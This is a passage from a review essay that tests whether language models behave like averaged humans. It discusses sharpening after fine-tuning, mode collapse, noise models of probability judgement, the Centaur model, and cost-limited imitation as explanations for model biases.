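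Lin adds that people who write online are disproportionately Western, educated, young and willing to express themselves in public, and that most of the text is recent. This skew matters more for biases that vary between cultures than for universal ones.

Developers then fine-tune the model by rewarding accurate and helpful answers, and they want it to outperform people on tests. Lin therefore argues that even perfectly representative training text would not produce a model that behaves like an average human. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) supports this by comparing how well pretrained and fine-tuned models predict human decisions. In games with several rounds, where people retaliate and build reputations, the pretrained models beat the fine-tuned ones by a ratio of 9.7 to 1. In simpler settings without a history, the fine-tuned models predicted better.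 The proposed explanation is that fine-tuned models predict the behaviour people endorse, which is close to what people actually do only in simple situations.

Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model more rational, though. Lin cites results showing that fine-tuned GPT-3 models were more prone to the conjunction fallacy than the pretrained ones. Whether fine-tuning makes a model more or less rational, the averaged-human hypothesis is more plausible for pretrained models than for chatbots. This fits with Cheung and colleagues' finding that omission bias appeared in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 but not in the pretrained version.

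### Three meanings of "average"

An averaged human could give the mean of people's estimates, a random draw from them, or the most common one. Suppose five people estimate the length of a river as 2,000, 2,000, 2,000, 6,000 and 8,000 km. The mean is 4,000 km and the most common answer is 2,000 km. A random draw has a three in five chance of being 2,000 km, and is otherwise 6,000 or 8,000 km.

These three kinds of model can have different biases. Suppose a high anchor changes the estimates to 2, 2, 2, 9 and 10, raising the mean from 4 to 5. A model that gives the mean shifts by 1, as people do on average. So does the average over many runs of a model that draws an estimate at random. A model that gives the most common answer doesn't shift, because that answer is still 2. It would have an R of 0, even though it matches the most common human answer with and without the anchor.

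A model can't give the mean answer to a question with only two options. If 70% of people answer yes, a model that picks at random from human answers will answer yes in 70% of runs, while a model that gives the most common human answer will answer yes every time. The variation in a model's answers across runs can therefore distinguish these two behaviors.

### Models' answers often vary too little

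In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It chose A in all 200 runs. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. But when asked for the whole distribution in one answer, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

The same thing happened with opinion surveys. Jang and colleagues described an American's age, education, income and other characteristics to GPT-4o and had it answer a survey question as that person. They repeated this 50 times for each of 100 combinations of person and question. In 57% of the combinations, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time.

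Jang and colleagues compared the simulated answers with real ones using total variation distance, the smallest share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. Across 100 survey questions, the pooled answers of the simulated people were 0.46 away from the real results. When GPT-4o directly estimated how the population had answered, the distance was 0.22. This gap is a problem for the argument above, because a model can learn the human distribution reasonably well and still not answer according to it.

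Much of the lost variety seems to come from fine-tuning. In three model families, the average distance from a requested distribution was about 0.2 for pretrained models and between 0.34 and 0.54 for their fine-tuned versions. For OLMo-2, a model whose developers released every stage of training, the distance grew from 0.24 to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 with each stage of fine-tuning. More training alone doesn't explain this, since a version of Qwen2.5 with further pretraining on code did slightly better than the original.

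There are exceptions. Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 came closer to a 70/30 split than the pretrained version did, with a distance of 0.02 against 0.15. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also found that answers vary too much for some combinations of model and dataset, and that fine-tuning can correct either too much or too little variety.

A model's moral ratings can differ widely from the human mean. Schröder and colleagues asked people and GPT-4o-mini to rate actions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). People rated executing a squad of surrendering enemy troops −2.49 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.37, while the model rated it −4 in all ten runs. Most of the model's other ratings were also more extreme than the human means, and they varied far less than people's. So the model was neither reporting the mean nor drawing at random from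 human answers. It may have been giving the most common human answer, if more people chose −4 than any other rating.

### Sharpening can strengthen one bias and weaken another

Many models seem to fall somewhere between drawing at random and always giving the commonest answer. Sharpening describes this middle ground. For a choice between two options, it turns the share of people who choose an option, p, into

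p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)

When g is 1, nothing changes. As g increases, the more popular option takes a larger and larger share.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, give a reason to expect this from fine-tuning. Human raters seem to like familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of responses that were equally correct, raters tended to find a response more helpful if a pretrained model gave it a higher probability. Suppose, then, that the reward for an answer is its quality plus α times the logarithm of its pretrained probability. Fine-tuning maximises this reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the pretrained model. The best solution is

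tuned probability ∝ (pretrained probability)^g × e^(quality/β), where g = 1 + α/β

If two answers are equally good, the quality factor cancels, leaving the sharpening formula with g above 1. The formula applies to the pretrained model's probabilities, so using human answer rates for p also requires the pretrained model to give each answer as often as people do.

The following figures are an illustration with g set to 2, not a fit to any real model.

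| | Control | Treatment | Bias effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias 1, people | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
| Bias 1, model | 15.5% | 84.5% | 69 points |
| Bias 2, people | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Bias 2, model | 1.2% | 15.5% | 14 points |

The same process with the same setting gives an R of 1.7 for one bias and 0.7 for the other. A mixture of stronger-than-human and weaker-than-human biases therefore does not by itself refute the averaged-human hypothesis if the hypothesis allows for sharpening.

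This version of the hypothesis predicts that human answer rates determine which biases grow. With g at 2, a small effect grows if the human rates are between about 26% and 74%, and shrinks otherwise. Stronger sharpening makes the pattern more extreme. In some of the tests by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o's two leading options were about 14 apart in log-odds. A g of about 17 would produce that gap from a 70/30 human split. At that g, a human shift from 30% to 70% becomes a shift from almost 0% to almost 100%, while a shift from 10% to 30% practically disappears.

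Log-odds allow a stricter test, because sharpening multiplies the log-odds of every answer by g. When g is 2, a shift from 30% to 70% grows from 1.69 to 3.39 in log-odds, and a shift from 10% to 30% grows from 1.35 to 2.70, so R is 2 for both biases. If sharpening were the whole explanation, a model tested at one temperature on two-option questions would have the same R, in log-odds, for every bias. To check this, researchers need the human answer rates in both conditions for each item, not just the size of the human effect.

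### Sharpening can't reverse a two-option choice

Sharpening can shrink an effect until it is too small to measure, but it can't reverse the effect's direction. The formula is a rising function, so if more people choose an option under treatment than under control, the sharpened rate is also higher under treatment. The same is true of any rising function, provided it is the same in both conditions.

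Sharpening also cannot move a rate from one side of 50% to the other, so it does not explain GPT-4's preference for certainty in two of Chen and colleagues' problems. In the disease problem, when the wording was about deaths, 22% of people chose the certain option. Sharpening with g at 2 would lower that to 7%. In the other problem, 92% of people gambled to avoid a certain loss, and the same sharpening would raise that to 99%. GPT-4 chose the certain option both times. Sharpening could explain this only if people's answers had changed a lot since the original experiments.

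*Tastes without distinction* (2026) compared simulated survey respondents with real ones on whether they liked 17 music genres. OpenAI's model overestimated the share of people who like folk music by 63.61 percentage points, so the true share must be below 37% and the simulated share above 63%. Sharpening can't explain a gap this large, even if it acts on each simulated person separately. It raises a person's probability of saying yes only if that probability is already above one half, so it can at most double the overall share, and doubling a share below 37% adds less than 37 points. The models overestimated the popularity of most genres, which looks more like a general tendency to say yes than an average of human tastes.

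A defender of the averaged-human view could appeal to the quality factor in *Verbalized Sampling*. If raters prefer cautious answers, fine-tuning both sharpens the log-odds of the certain option and adds a constant to them. With g at 2 and a constant of 6, the human rates of 72% and 22% in the disease problem rise to almost 100% and to 97%. The framing effect shrinks from 50 points to 3, which is close to what GPT-4 showed. But this explanation depends mostly on the raters' taste for caution, which can differ from one kind of question to another. If raters also favoured different answers under the two wordings, the effect could even reverse.

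Omission bias is harder to judge. When helping others required no action, the models chose to help 99.25% of the time, while people did so about half the time. Sharpening leaves a rate of exactly 50% unchanged, but if the human rate were 55%, a g of about 24 would raise it to 99%. When helping did require action, however, the models stayed near 50%. Such strong sharpening would raise even 52% to 87%, so the human rate there would have to be almost exactly 50%, which is possible but would be a coincidence.

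### Reversals in averages and on rating scales

The rule against reversals applies to single items, not to averages over several items. Suppose a frame raises the human rate from 5% to 25% on one item and lowers it from 55% to 45% on another. The average human effect is +5 points. With g at 2, the model's effects would be about +10 and −20 points, for an average of −5. A reversed average is therefore much weaker evidence against the hypothesis than a reversal on a single item where people clearly show the usual effect.

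Rating scales allow reversals even on a single item, because the mean and the commonest answer can move in opposite directions. Imagine 100 people using a scale from 1 to 7. Under control, 60 of them choose 4 and 40 choose 3. Under treatment, 40 choose 3, 30 choose 5 and 30 choose 6. The mean rises from 3.6 to 4.5, but the commonest answer falls from 4 to 3. If each answer's share is raised to the power g and the results are rescaled to add up to 100%, the effect changes as follows:

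| | Control mean | Treatment mean | Bias effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.60 | 4.50 | +0.90 |
| Model, g = 2 | 3.69 | 4.32 | +0.63 |
| Model, g = 5 | 3.88 | 3.80 | −0.08 |
| Model, commonest answer only | 4.00 | 3.00 | −1.00 |

This model only copies people, yet its bias can be weaker than theirs or reversed, depending on g. The example needs an unusual pattern, in which the treatment moves some people up a lot but not others. Most biases probably don't work this way on most items, so a reversal on a rating scale is still evidence against the hypothesis. The reversed framing effect that Kraishan found in newer models is one such case. It comes from rating scales, and there are no human answers to show whether people split this way.

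### Human and model effects don't match well in size

Even with sharpening, an averaged human should tend to have large biases where people have large ones. The correlation of 0.95 for moral judgements doesn't test this, because two sets of ratings can agree closely and still shift by different amounts when something in the question changes.

Schröder and colleagues altered a few words in each of 30 of the moral scenarios, which changed the meaning while keeping the text similar. People approved of campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.6) but not rightfully convicted ones (−1.35). GPT-4o-mini rated the two almost the same, at 3.86 and 3.81. Across all 30 scenarios, people's ratings moved by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. The correlation between people's ratings and those of the four models tested was at least 0.97 on the original items, but between 0.46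 and 0.64 on the reworded ones.

One explanation is that the models had seen the original scenarios, or very similar text, in training. Some of the new versions are also bizarre, such as closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito, and people disagreed more about how to rate them. These changes of meaning ought to affect the answer, so the experiment doesn't measure a cognitive bias. But it does show that a close match between a model's ratings and people's is little evidence that the model's ratings will shift as people's do when a scenario changes.

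*Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2025) directly compared the size of human and model biases. The study used about 136,000 labels from more than 8,000 people, who had judged whether social media posts were hateful. The researchers had a language model called Solar label the same posts while playing each of these people, based on characteristics such as age, gender, religion and education. They looked for biases in how one group of annotators judged hate against a particular target, compared with everyone else.

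Each bias was measured in two ways. Prevalence is the share of comparisons in which the group and the other annotators disagree. Intensity is how one-sided the disagreements are, from −1 to +1. If the group and the others disagree in 30 comparisons out of 100, and the group sees more hate in 24 of the 30, the prevalence is 0.30 and the intensity is (24 − 6)/30, or +0.6.

People showed a statistically significant bias in 900 of the 1,950 combinations of annotator group and target, but Solar showed one in only 65. In the 36 combinations where both were biased, the correlation between human and model biases was 0.491 for prevalence and −0.105 for intensity. Solar therefore tended to show frequent disagreements where people did, but the direction and strength of its bias had no clear relation to people's. Three other models gave similar results for intensity, with the highest correlation at 0.108.

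This result counts against the idea that a model contains a faithful mixture of human viewpoints, but the evidence is limited. With 36 combinations, the 95% interval for the intensity correlation runs from about −0.42 to +0.23, and it should be wider because the same annotators appear in many combinations. The models were also small, with roughly 4 to 11 billion parameters. In addition, the biases are differences between social groups, which a model could get wrong while still matching the average of everyone. Abramski and colleagues, who measured social biases through word associations, found more mixed results, with models resembling people on some biases and differing on others.

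*Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison for a cognitive bias. In its experiment, 600 people estimated the temperature of a room from a thermometer with no units, on a scale from 50 to 250. They knew that the thermometer might be unreliable, and their first estimates were mostly lower than its reading, probably because high numbers seemed implausible for a room. GPT agents on the same task did not share this downward bias. A model that gave the mean human answer would have shown the bias, but one that gave the most common answer might not have, if most people copied the thermometer and a minority went far below it.

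### Models trained on human choices

If ordinary models do not behave like averaged humans, training them on human choices might make them do so. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They trained the model, also called Centaur, to predict only the participants' responses, not the surrounding instructions. For people who were not in the training data, it typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the response they made, compared with 56% for Llama without this training and 57% for cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks.

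These numbers can support either side. Llama was almost as good as the specialised models before it was trained on human choices, and that training added parameters equal to only 0.15% of its size, so pretraining may have supplied much of what was needed. But the training improved the fit in every experiment, so Llama's answers did not already match the human distribution.

Binz and colleagues say that Centaur reproduces the range of behaviour in the population. In a learning task where some people plan ahead and others repeat whatever was rewarded before, its simulated runs included both strategies and mixtures of them. Each run would then resemble a random draw from human behaviour rather than an average. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) says that data from such models are often hard to distinguish from human behaviour, but recommends continual checks against new human data.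 *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports, based on ten human experiments, that theories developed on Centaur's simulated choices can generalise to people.

Critics reply that predicting a person's next choice is much easier than behaving like a person. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, give the example of a task with two options, where the better option becomes the worse one halfway through. A model that always repeats the person's last choice will predict most choices correctly, because people rarely switch. But when it plays by itself, it never switches. Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted people's choices in this task better than Llama did, but when it played by itself, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs not at all. In another task, people explore more when they have more turns left in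 which to use what they learn, but Centaur's own choices did not show this effect. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration on the same task, but they used different measures.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for four tasks with an order to always answer "J". Centaur did not follow the order and still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models. It was probably relying on patterns in the sequence of earlier choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. It did better with the real instructions, so it can't rely on these patterns alone.

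*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a different objection, that a close fit to human choices doesn't show that the model works like a human mind. This is compatible with the averaged-human hypothesis, which is only about answers. The objection about prediction is more serious, because a model that predicts people well from their earlier choices may still give answers of its own that shift by the wrong amount between control and treatment. New items are another difficulty for the hypothesis. On the reworded moral scenarios, Centaur's ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with people's, compared with 0.64 for Llama, which had none of the training on human choices.

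## Single processes that could strengthen some biases and weaken others

A common process is a single cause that accounts for the size and direction of several biases with the same settings throughout. Sharpening can make some biases stronger than in people and others weaker, but it can't reverse a choice between two options. Other single processes might explain more. Researchers have worked out two in enough detail to test. One is random error in handling information, and the other is imitation of people that weakens when its disadvantages become large.

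### Origin, computation and statistical factor

Two biases can come from "one process" in three senses. They can share an origin, meaning the same part of training produced both. They can share a computation, meaning the network goes through the same internal steps when it shows either one. Or they can share a statistical factor, meaning models with more of one bias tend to have more of the other, so a single score for each model helps to predict both.

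Any of these can hold without the others. Omission bias and the bias towards "no" both seem to come from chatbot training, which suggests a shared origin. But GPT-4o once showed omission bias without the bias towards "no", so the two probably don't depend on a single computation.

A shared computation doesn't guarantee a statistical factor either, because a correlation requires differences between models. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested 46 models with published weights on everyday causal reasoning and found that they tended to make the same errors, even on individual questions. If one computation caused two of those errors and was equally strong in every model, it wouldn't make the errors correlate across models.

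A common factor can also appear when biases don't share a computation. Suppose two biases come from unrelated faults, and developers fix both faults over the same two years. Newer models will then have less of both biases than older ones, so the biases will correlate across models.

A single computation can have several settings. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), people and models played a game with four buttons, one of which shows red 90% of the time while the others show it half the time. Players try buttons for several rounds and then name the odd one out. One formula describes all the players, with separate settings for things like memory, strategy and a preference for particular buttons. In eight models, longer reasoning cut the losses from misjudging the evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but the losses from trying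 the wrong buttons by only 3.0. Someone who saw only these two numbers might conclude that the models use two unrelated processes, even though one formula describes their play.

### Why the settings have to be fixed in advance

A single process with one fixed setting can look like several processes when its inputs differ. For example, a system that moves every probability a fifth of the way towards 50% would judge a 5% risk to be 14% and a 95% chance to be 86%, but would get a coin toss right. A study of rare diseases would find that this system overestimates probabilities, a study of reliable machines would find that it underestimates them, and a study of coin tosses would find no bias.

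The opposite mistake is to choose a new setting for each bias, which lets a single process fit almost any results. Hilbert (2012), in *Toward a Synthesis of Cognitive Biases*, criticises computer simulations of human judgement for this, because researchers had adjusted the settings to produce the bias they wanted. A single-process account is testable only if researchers fix its settings on one bias and then use them to predict others. In the example above, the answer of 14% for a 5% risk fixes the strength of the pull, so the answer for an 80% chance should be 74%, and any other answer counts against the account.

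### How random error produces a consistent bias

Random errors near the end of a scale mostly go one way, so they don't cancel out. Someone who misremembers how often a very rare event happens can easily overestimate it but has little room to underestimate it.

Hilbert uses this idea to explain eight human biases as the result of noise, meaning random mix-ups between the evidence people see, their memory of it and the estimate they give. The biases include conservatism, where estimates are not extreme enough, and subadditivity, where people's estimates for the parts of something add up to more than their estimate for the whole. Hilbert attributes five of the eight to the same kind of noise, between evidence and estimate, and the other three, two of which concern confidence, to three further kinds. So even this unifying theory has four mechanisms. Hilbert claims only that noise is enough to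 produce the biases, and does not rule out other causes.

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, offer a more exact model. A person judges how likely an event is by counting the remembered episodes in which it happened, but misreads each episode with probability d. If the event's true share is p, the person correctly counts (1 − d)p of the episodes and wrongly counts another d(1 − p). The average estimate is therefore

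(1 − d)p + d(1 − p) = (1 − 2d)p + d

With d at 0.10, this is the system that moves every probability a fifth of the way towards 50%. The same formula gives subadditivity. If people estimate the probabilities of n events that can't happen together, their estimates add up to (n − 1)d more than their estimate of the probability that one of the events happens. An excess of 20 points with three events means that d is 0.10, and that value can be used to predict other judgements.

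The model also predicts that, whatever the value of d, people's estimates for A and for B will have the same total, on average, as their estimates for "A and B" and "A or B". The two totals are equal in probability theory. In the model, each estimate is biased, but the biases cancel when one total is subtracted from the other, because each total contains two estimates. In experiments, the difference between the totals did average close to zero. This would be hard to explain if people judged each probability by an unrelated rule of thumb.

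Language models show some of the same pattern. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather, and combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. As in people, the more the added terms outnumbered the subtracted ones, the larger the errors were. Larger models gave more consistent answers and had smaller errors, which fits the idea that they are less noisy.

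But Zhu and Griffiths prefer another explanation, in which a model behaves as if it takes a few samples and combines them with a cautious initial guess. With N samples and a guess of strength β, the average estimate is

(N × p + β) / (N + 2β)

This is the noise formula with d equal to β/(N + 2β), so eight samples and a β of 1 give a d of 0.10. Because the formulas have the same form, average answers can't distinguish a system that misreads its evidence from one that reasonably adjusts for a small sample. A system that answered 50% to everything would also produce errors that grow this way, even though it estimated nothing.

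### The conjunction fallacy

The conjunction fallacy is harder for the noise model to explain. In the best-known example, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and more than 80% rank "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more likely than "bank teller". If d is the same for both statements, the average estimate for the conjunction can't exceed the average for the single event. Individual estimates vary, so some people will rank the conjunction higher, but never more than half.

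*Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2016) accounts for higher rates of the conjunction fallacy by giving conjunctions a higher error rate than single events, since checking for two things offers more chances to go wrong. In this example, the conjunction has twice the error rate of the single event.

| | True probability | Error rate | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
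| Noisy system, single event | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Noisy system, conjunction | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Less noisy system, single event | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.212 |
| Less noisy system, conjunction | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.178 |

The noisy system rates the conjunction as more probable than the single event, even on average. When both error rates fall to a fifth of their original level, this fallacy disappears from the averages, but the system still overestimates the single event by 1.2 points, down from 6. This difference could look like evidence that the two biases have separate causes, although only the noise has changed.

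The error rates in the noisy system are much higher than those that fit people. In experiments where participants judged the proportions of coloured shapes, the best-fitting rates were 0.05 for single events and 0.09 for conjunctions. With those rates, the estimates in the example would be 0.23 for the single event and 0.213 for the conjunction, so there would be no fallacy on average. An average fallacy would appear only if the single event's true probability was within about 3 percentage points of the conjunction's.

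Costello and Watts also simulated an older experiment in which the conjunction fallacy was common for some conjunctions and rare for others. With error rates of 0.05 and 0.065, the simulated frequencies had a correlation of 0.95 with the real ones. However, the program searched for a suitable true probability for each conjunction, which makes the high correlation less impressive. The simulation also got the size of some errors wrong. In one scenario, people gave the less likely event an average probability of 0.21 and the conjunction 0.42, while the simulation gave the conjunction only 0.22.

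*First steps to a constructor theory of cognition* (2019) argues that there is no reason to assume in advance that conjunctions are noisier than single events. Costello and Watts have some independent evidence for this extra noise, since people's estimates varied more for conjunctions in both experiments with shapes. Crupi and Tentori (2016), in *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality*, argue from other experiments that noise does not explain the fallacy. They add that even if it did, the resulting judgements would still be biased.

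### Which biases should shrink together

If a model is less noisy than people, its conservatism and subadditivity should both be smaller than people's by the same proportion. The error in a single estimate is d(1 − 2p) and the excess in subadditivity is (n − 1)d, so in both cases R equals the model's d divided by people's. If d were 0.02 for the model and 0.10 for people, R would be 0.2 for both biases. The conjunction fallacy should also be rarer in the model, though not in proportion to d.

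Framing would behave differently. Suppose a frame changes someone's underlying judgement from 40% to 60%. Noise multiplies any difference by 1 − 2d, so the reported shift would be 16 points for people, with d at 0.10, and 19.2 points for the less noisy model, with d at 0.02. The model's framing effect would be 1.2 times as large as people's, while its conservatism would be only a fifth of theirs. This example goes beyond the probability estimates that Costello and Watts set out to explain, but it shows how changing one setting of one process could strengthen some biases and weaken others.

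Less noise can't strengthen them by much, though. If people's d is 0.05, as in the experiments with shapes, a system with no noise would have an R of only 1/0.9, or 1.11, but GPT-4's framing effect in the lung cancer case was about 1.9 times the size of physicians'. Noise can't reverse an effect either, because the formula always gives a higher estimate for a higher true probability as long as d is below 0.5.

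### Results that don't fit the noise account

GPT-5 commits the conjunction fallacy about a third as often as people, as we would expect if it were less noisy. Noise is a much harder way to explain the results for Jev, a model that chooses between fixed options and returns probabilities instead of text. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jev answered a classic conjunction problem correctly in all 500 responses, but was wrong in all 500 on an edited version with the same structure.

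In the edited version, Jev strongly preferred an incorrect answer, giving the correct one a probability of only 2% to 3%. Its 500 identical answers would not show this on their own, because Jev always selects the option it gives the highest probability, so even a slight preference would produce them. Across 30 conjunction tasks, Jev broke the conjunction rule in 54% of responses, and the rate varied greatly with the wording and the order of the answers. Noise could explain this only if its amount differed for each version of what is logically the same problem.

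The direction of errors also differs between models. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for the probability of a claim, then separately for the probabilities from which it could be calculated. In one set of questions, the claim was a conjunction of smaller claims and the evidence was described only in words. DeepSeek V4-Pro's direct answers tended to be higher than the probabilities calculated from its other answers, by 0.19 in log-odds, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's tended to be lower, by 0.32. Changing a single error rate would mainly change the size of such a gap. Opposite directions on the same questions suggest that the models differ in some other way, perhaps in how much noisier their estimates are for conjunctions.

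Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate random variation from stable inconsistency. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash varied about equally with the wording, by 0.53 and 0.50. After subtracting this variation, GLM's remaining inconsistency was 0.11 and Gemini's was 0.28. The difference is uncertain because the margins of error overlap, but it suggests that equally variable models can differ in bias. Stable inconsistency alone doesn't refute Costello and Watts, since the kind of noise they describe leaves a bias that averaging can't remove.

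GPT-4o's overconfidence also isn't simply a larger amount of the noise found in people. If stated confidence is a noisy reading of the real chance of being right, a 10-point drop in confidence should go with a drop of less than 10 points in accuracy. People show this pattern, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell more than twice as fast as its confidence.

The kinds of mistakes models make offer weaker evidence. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared 38 models and found that fallacies typical of people made up a larger share of stronger models' errors (correlation 0.364). Random slips would not obviously produce this trend. However, a model can have a higher share of human-like errors but fewer of them in total, for example 12 out of 20 errors instead of 40 out of 100.

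Some economists now attribute human biases to a few shared processes, rather than to one process or a separate one for each bias. *The Cognitive Turn in Behavioral Economics* (Enke, 2024) traces many apparently separate biases to five general ways of simplifying a decision, including noisy approximation. *Noise and Bias*, an economics talk, proposes that people sometimes calculate values imprecisely and sometimes use simple shortcuts. Language models might also have a few shared processes, which would explain why noise accounts for some of their biases and not others.

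### Imitation that depends on its cost

Yechiam and Tarabeih suspected a different process, in which models copy reported human behaviour whether or not it makes sense, but copy it less when doing so would lose money. They tested GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B in four studies, with 100 runs of each model in each condition.

The first study used two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In half of the runs, the models were told that people preferred Tenits, for example choosing 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. In the other half, they were told the reverse. The models then chose between a lottery that paid 10 units in one currency or the other and a sure payment in a single currency. When the sure payment was also 10 units, copying people's preference cost nothing, and in 37.5% of runs the model took the sure payment when it was in the popular currency but not when it was in the other. When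 the sure payment was only 5 units, copying cost half the money, and the figure fell to 17.0%.

In the second study, the reported choices revealed no preference. For example, the models learned that people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, which anyone would do if the currencies were worth the same. Both models still favoured the currency that people had chosen, and in its explanations, GPT-4o always treated the choice as a sign of preference. The effect size was 0.72 (Cohen's d, the difference in standard deviations). Yechiam and Tarabeih give the effect in the first study as 0.61 in one place and 0.82 in another, so it is unclear which study had the larger effect, but choices that revealed no preference influenced the models about as much as real preferences did. The influence again weakened as the cost rose.

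In the third study, on loss aversion, the models read about an invented experiment in which people could accept or refuse coin tosses that would win them $6 or lose them between $2 and $7. In one version most people refused to risk $5 to win $6, and in the other most people accepted even when the possible loss was also $6. GPT-4o's loss aversion coefficient was about 1.24 after the loss-averse version and 1.07 after the other. Qwen's coefficients were 1.74 and about 0.93. The stated number of participants, 43 or 10,583, made almost no difference.

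This study's result on cost was less clear. The two versions differed by 40 percentage points in people's acceptance of every coin toss, so plain copying would have shifted the models equally on all of them. If cost were the only limit, GPT-4o should have copied most when the possible loss and gain were both $6, because refusing that toss costs nothing on average. Instead, it copied more when the loss was $5 and the gain was still $6, where refusing costs an average of $0.50. Qwen showed no clear difference.

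Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that the models were already slightly loss-averse, so that a possible $6 gain only offset a possible $5 loss. This is plausible, but it adds a parameter to the explanation after the result is known. To test it, researchers would need to measure each model's break-even point first and then predict where copying should be strongest.

In the fourth study, the models read a real scientific abstract that described loss aversion as a bias, then made decisions about similar coin tosses with losses of up to $10. The three abstracts came from the meta-analyses mentioned earlier, whose human averages range from 1.07 to 1.96. GPT-4o's coefficient was 1.79 after the abstract reporting the strongest bias and 1.04 after the one reporting the weakest. Qwen's coefficients differed much less, at 1.17 and 1.05. When GPT-4o read the full papers, its coefficients were 1.52 and 1.08.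 Reading that a behaviour is a bias therefore did not stop the models from adopting it, and GPT-4o was most biased after the paper that reported the largest bias.

### Cheap biases and costly ones

Together, these results suggest a rule that could produce a mixture of strong and weak biases. Suppose that a model's log-odds of making the human choice are

m − c × L

where m is the pull of imitation, L is what the choice loses and c is the model's sensitivity to losses. In an invented case, m is 2 when the model knows of a human bias and 0 when it doesn't, and c is 1. If the biased choice costs nothing, imitation raises its probability from 50% to 88%, a bias effect of 38 points. If it costs 4 units, the probability rises only from 2% to 12%, an effect of 10 points. Were the human effect 20 points in both cases, R would be 1.9 for the cheap bias and 0.5 for the costly one.

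In this example, the tendency to imitate stays equally strong, but the cost outweighs it. The first study suggests that the tendency itself also weakens as the cost rises, because the influence of people's preferences fell with cost even in an analysis based on log-odds. A follow-up test also suggests this. When GPT-4o answered all the coin tosses together, the reported human behaviour affected its answers only where losses equalled gains, so that copying cost nothing.

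These experiments are limited evidence about biases in general. The models copied behaviour described in the prompt, whereas the biases they show on ordinary tests would have to come from training. In the fourth study, they were also told to answer using only the information provided, so they may have been following instructions. The studies had no human participants, used two models that are now old and measured cost only in money. They also did not compare a bias that costs little with a different kind of bias that costs a lot, the comparison most relevant to explaining the mixture of stronger and weaker biases.

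### Predictions for four biases

The imitation account applies to ordinary tests only if models learn human biases in training and a wrong or harmful answer counts as a disadvantage. The predictions for noise depend on the model being less noisy than people.

| Bias | Noise | Imitation limited by cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Weaker, if a poor memory makes people rely on the anchor | Strong, if following the anchor has no obvious cost |
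| Framing | At most slightly stronger, never reversed | Strong when the options are equally good |
| Omission bias | No clear prediction | Weaker when doing nothing causes more harm |
| Base-rate neglect | Weaker | Weaker, because it makes answers less accurate |

Hilbert says that anchoring and framing may require a substantial extension of the noise theory. With anchoring, people may start from the anchor and search memory for a better answer, in which case the anchor would have more influence when memory is poor. Jev's results are compatible with this. Imperatrice and colleagues told it the total of two dice before it recommended a prison sentence for shoplifting. Its average sentence was 0.30 months longer after a total of 9 than after a total of 3. In an earlier experiment with the same totals, legal professionals' sentences differed by 2.53 months, so R is about 0.12. The comparison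 is rough because the professionals threw the dice themselves. Such a weak effect is harder to explain by imitation, since the task stated no disadvantage to following the dice.

GPT-4 showed no framing effect on the disease outbreak problem, although framing should be the easiest bias to copy because the options in the classic problem have the same expected outcome. Seven newer models tended to show a reversed effect on management problems. Jev chose the certain option in 100% of responses with gain wording and 97% with loss wording, a far smaller drop than in people. Its probabilities changed much more than its choices. The loss wording raised the probability of the risky option by 34 points in the classic problem but lowered it by 11 points in an edited problem. Imitation could explain the increase, since the famous result is widely published, but neither account explains the decrease.

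Omission bias is the clearest evidence against both accounts. When inaction causes more harm, copying people's preference for it leads to worse outcomes, so the copying account predicts that models will show the bias less than people do. But models show it more in moral dilemmas, and they also show it in everyday dilemmas, where people don't. Models might be imitating cautious moral advice instead of behaviour, but that would be a different theory. Noise would pull choices towards 50%, so it can't explain why models almost always chose to help when helping required no action.

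Both accounts correctly predict that models neglect base rates less than people do. In the disease test described earlier, where the right answer is about 8%, a system with a d of 0.05 misreads the 1% base rate as 5.9% and answers 36%, while one with a d of 0.01 answers 15%. Noise can't easily explain the common human answer of 90%, though, because the system would have to read the base rate as 50%, which requires a d of 0.5 and no information from memory.

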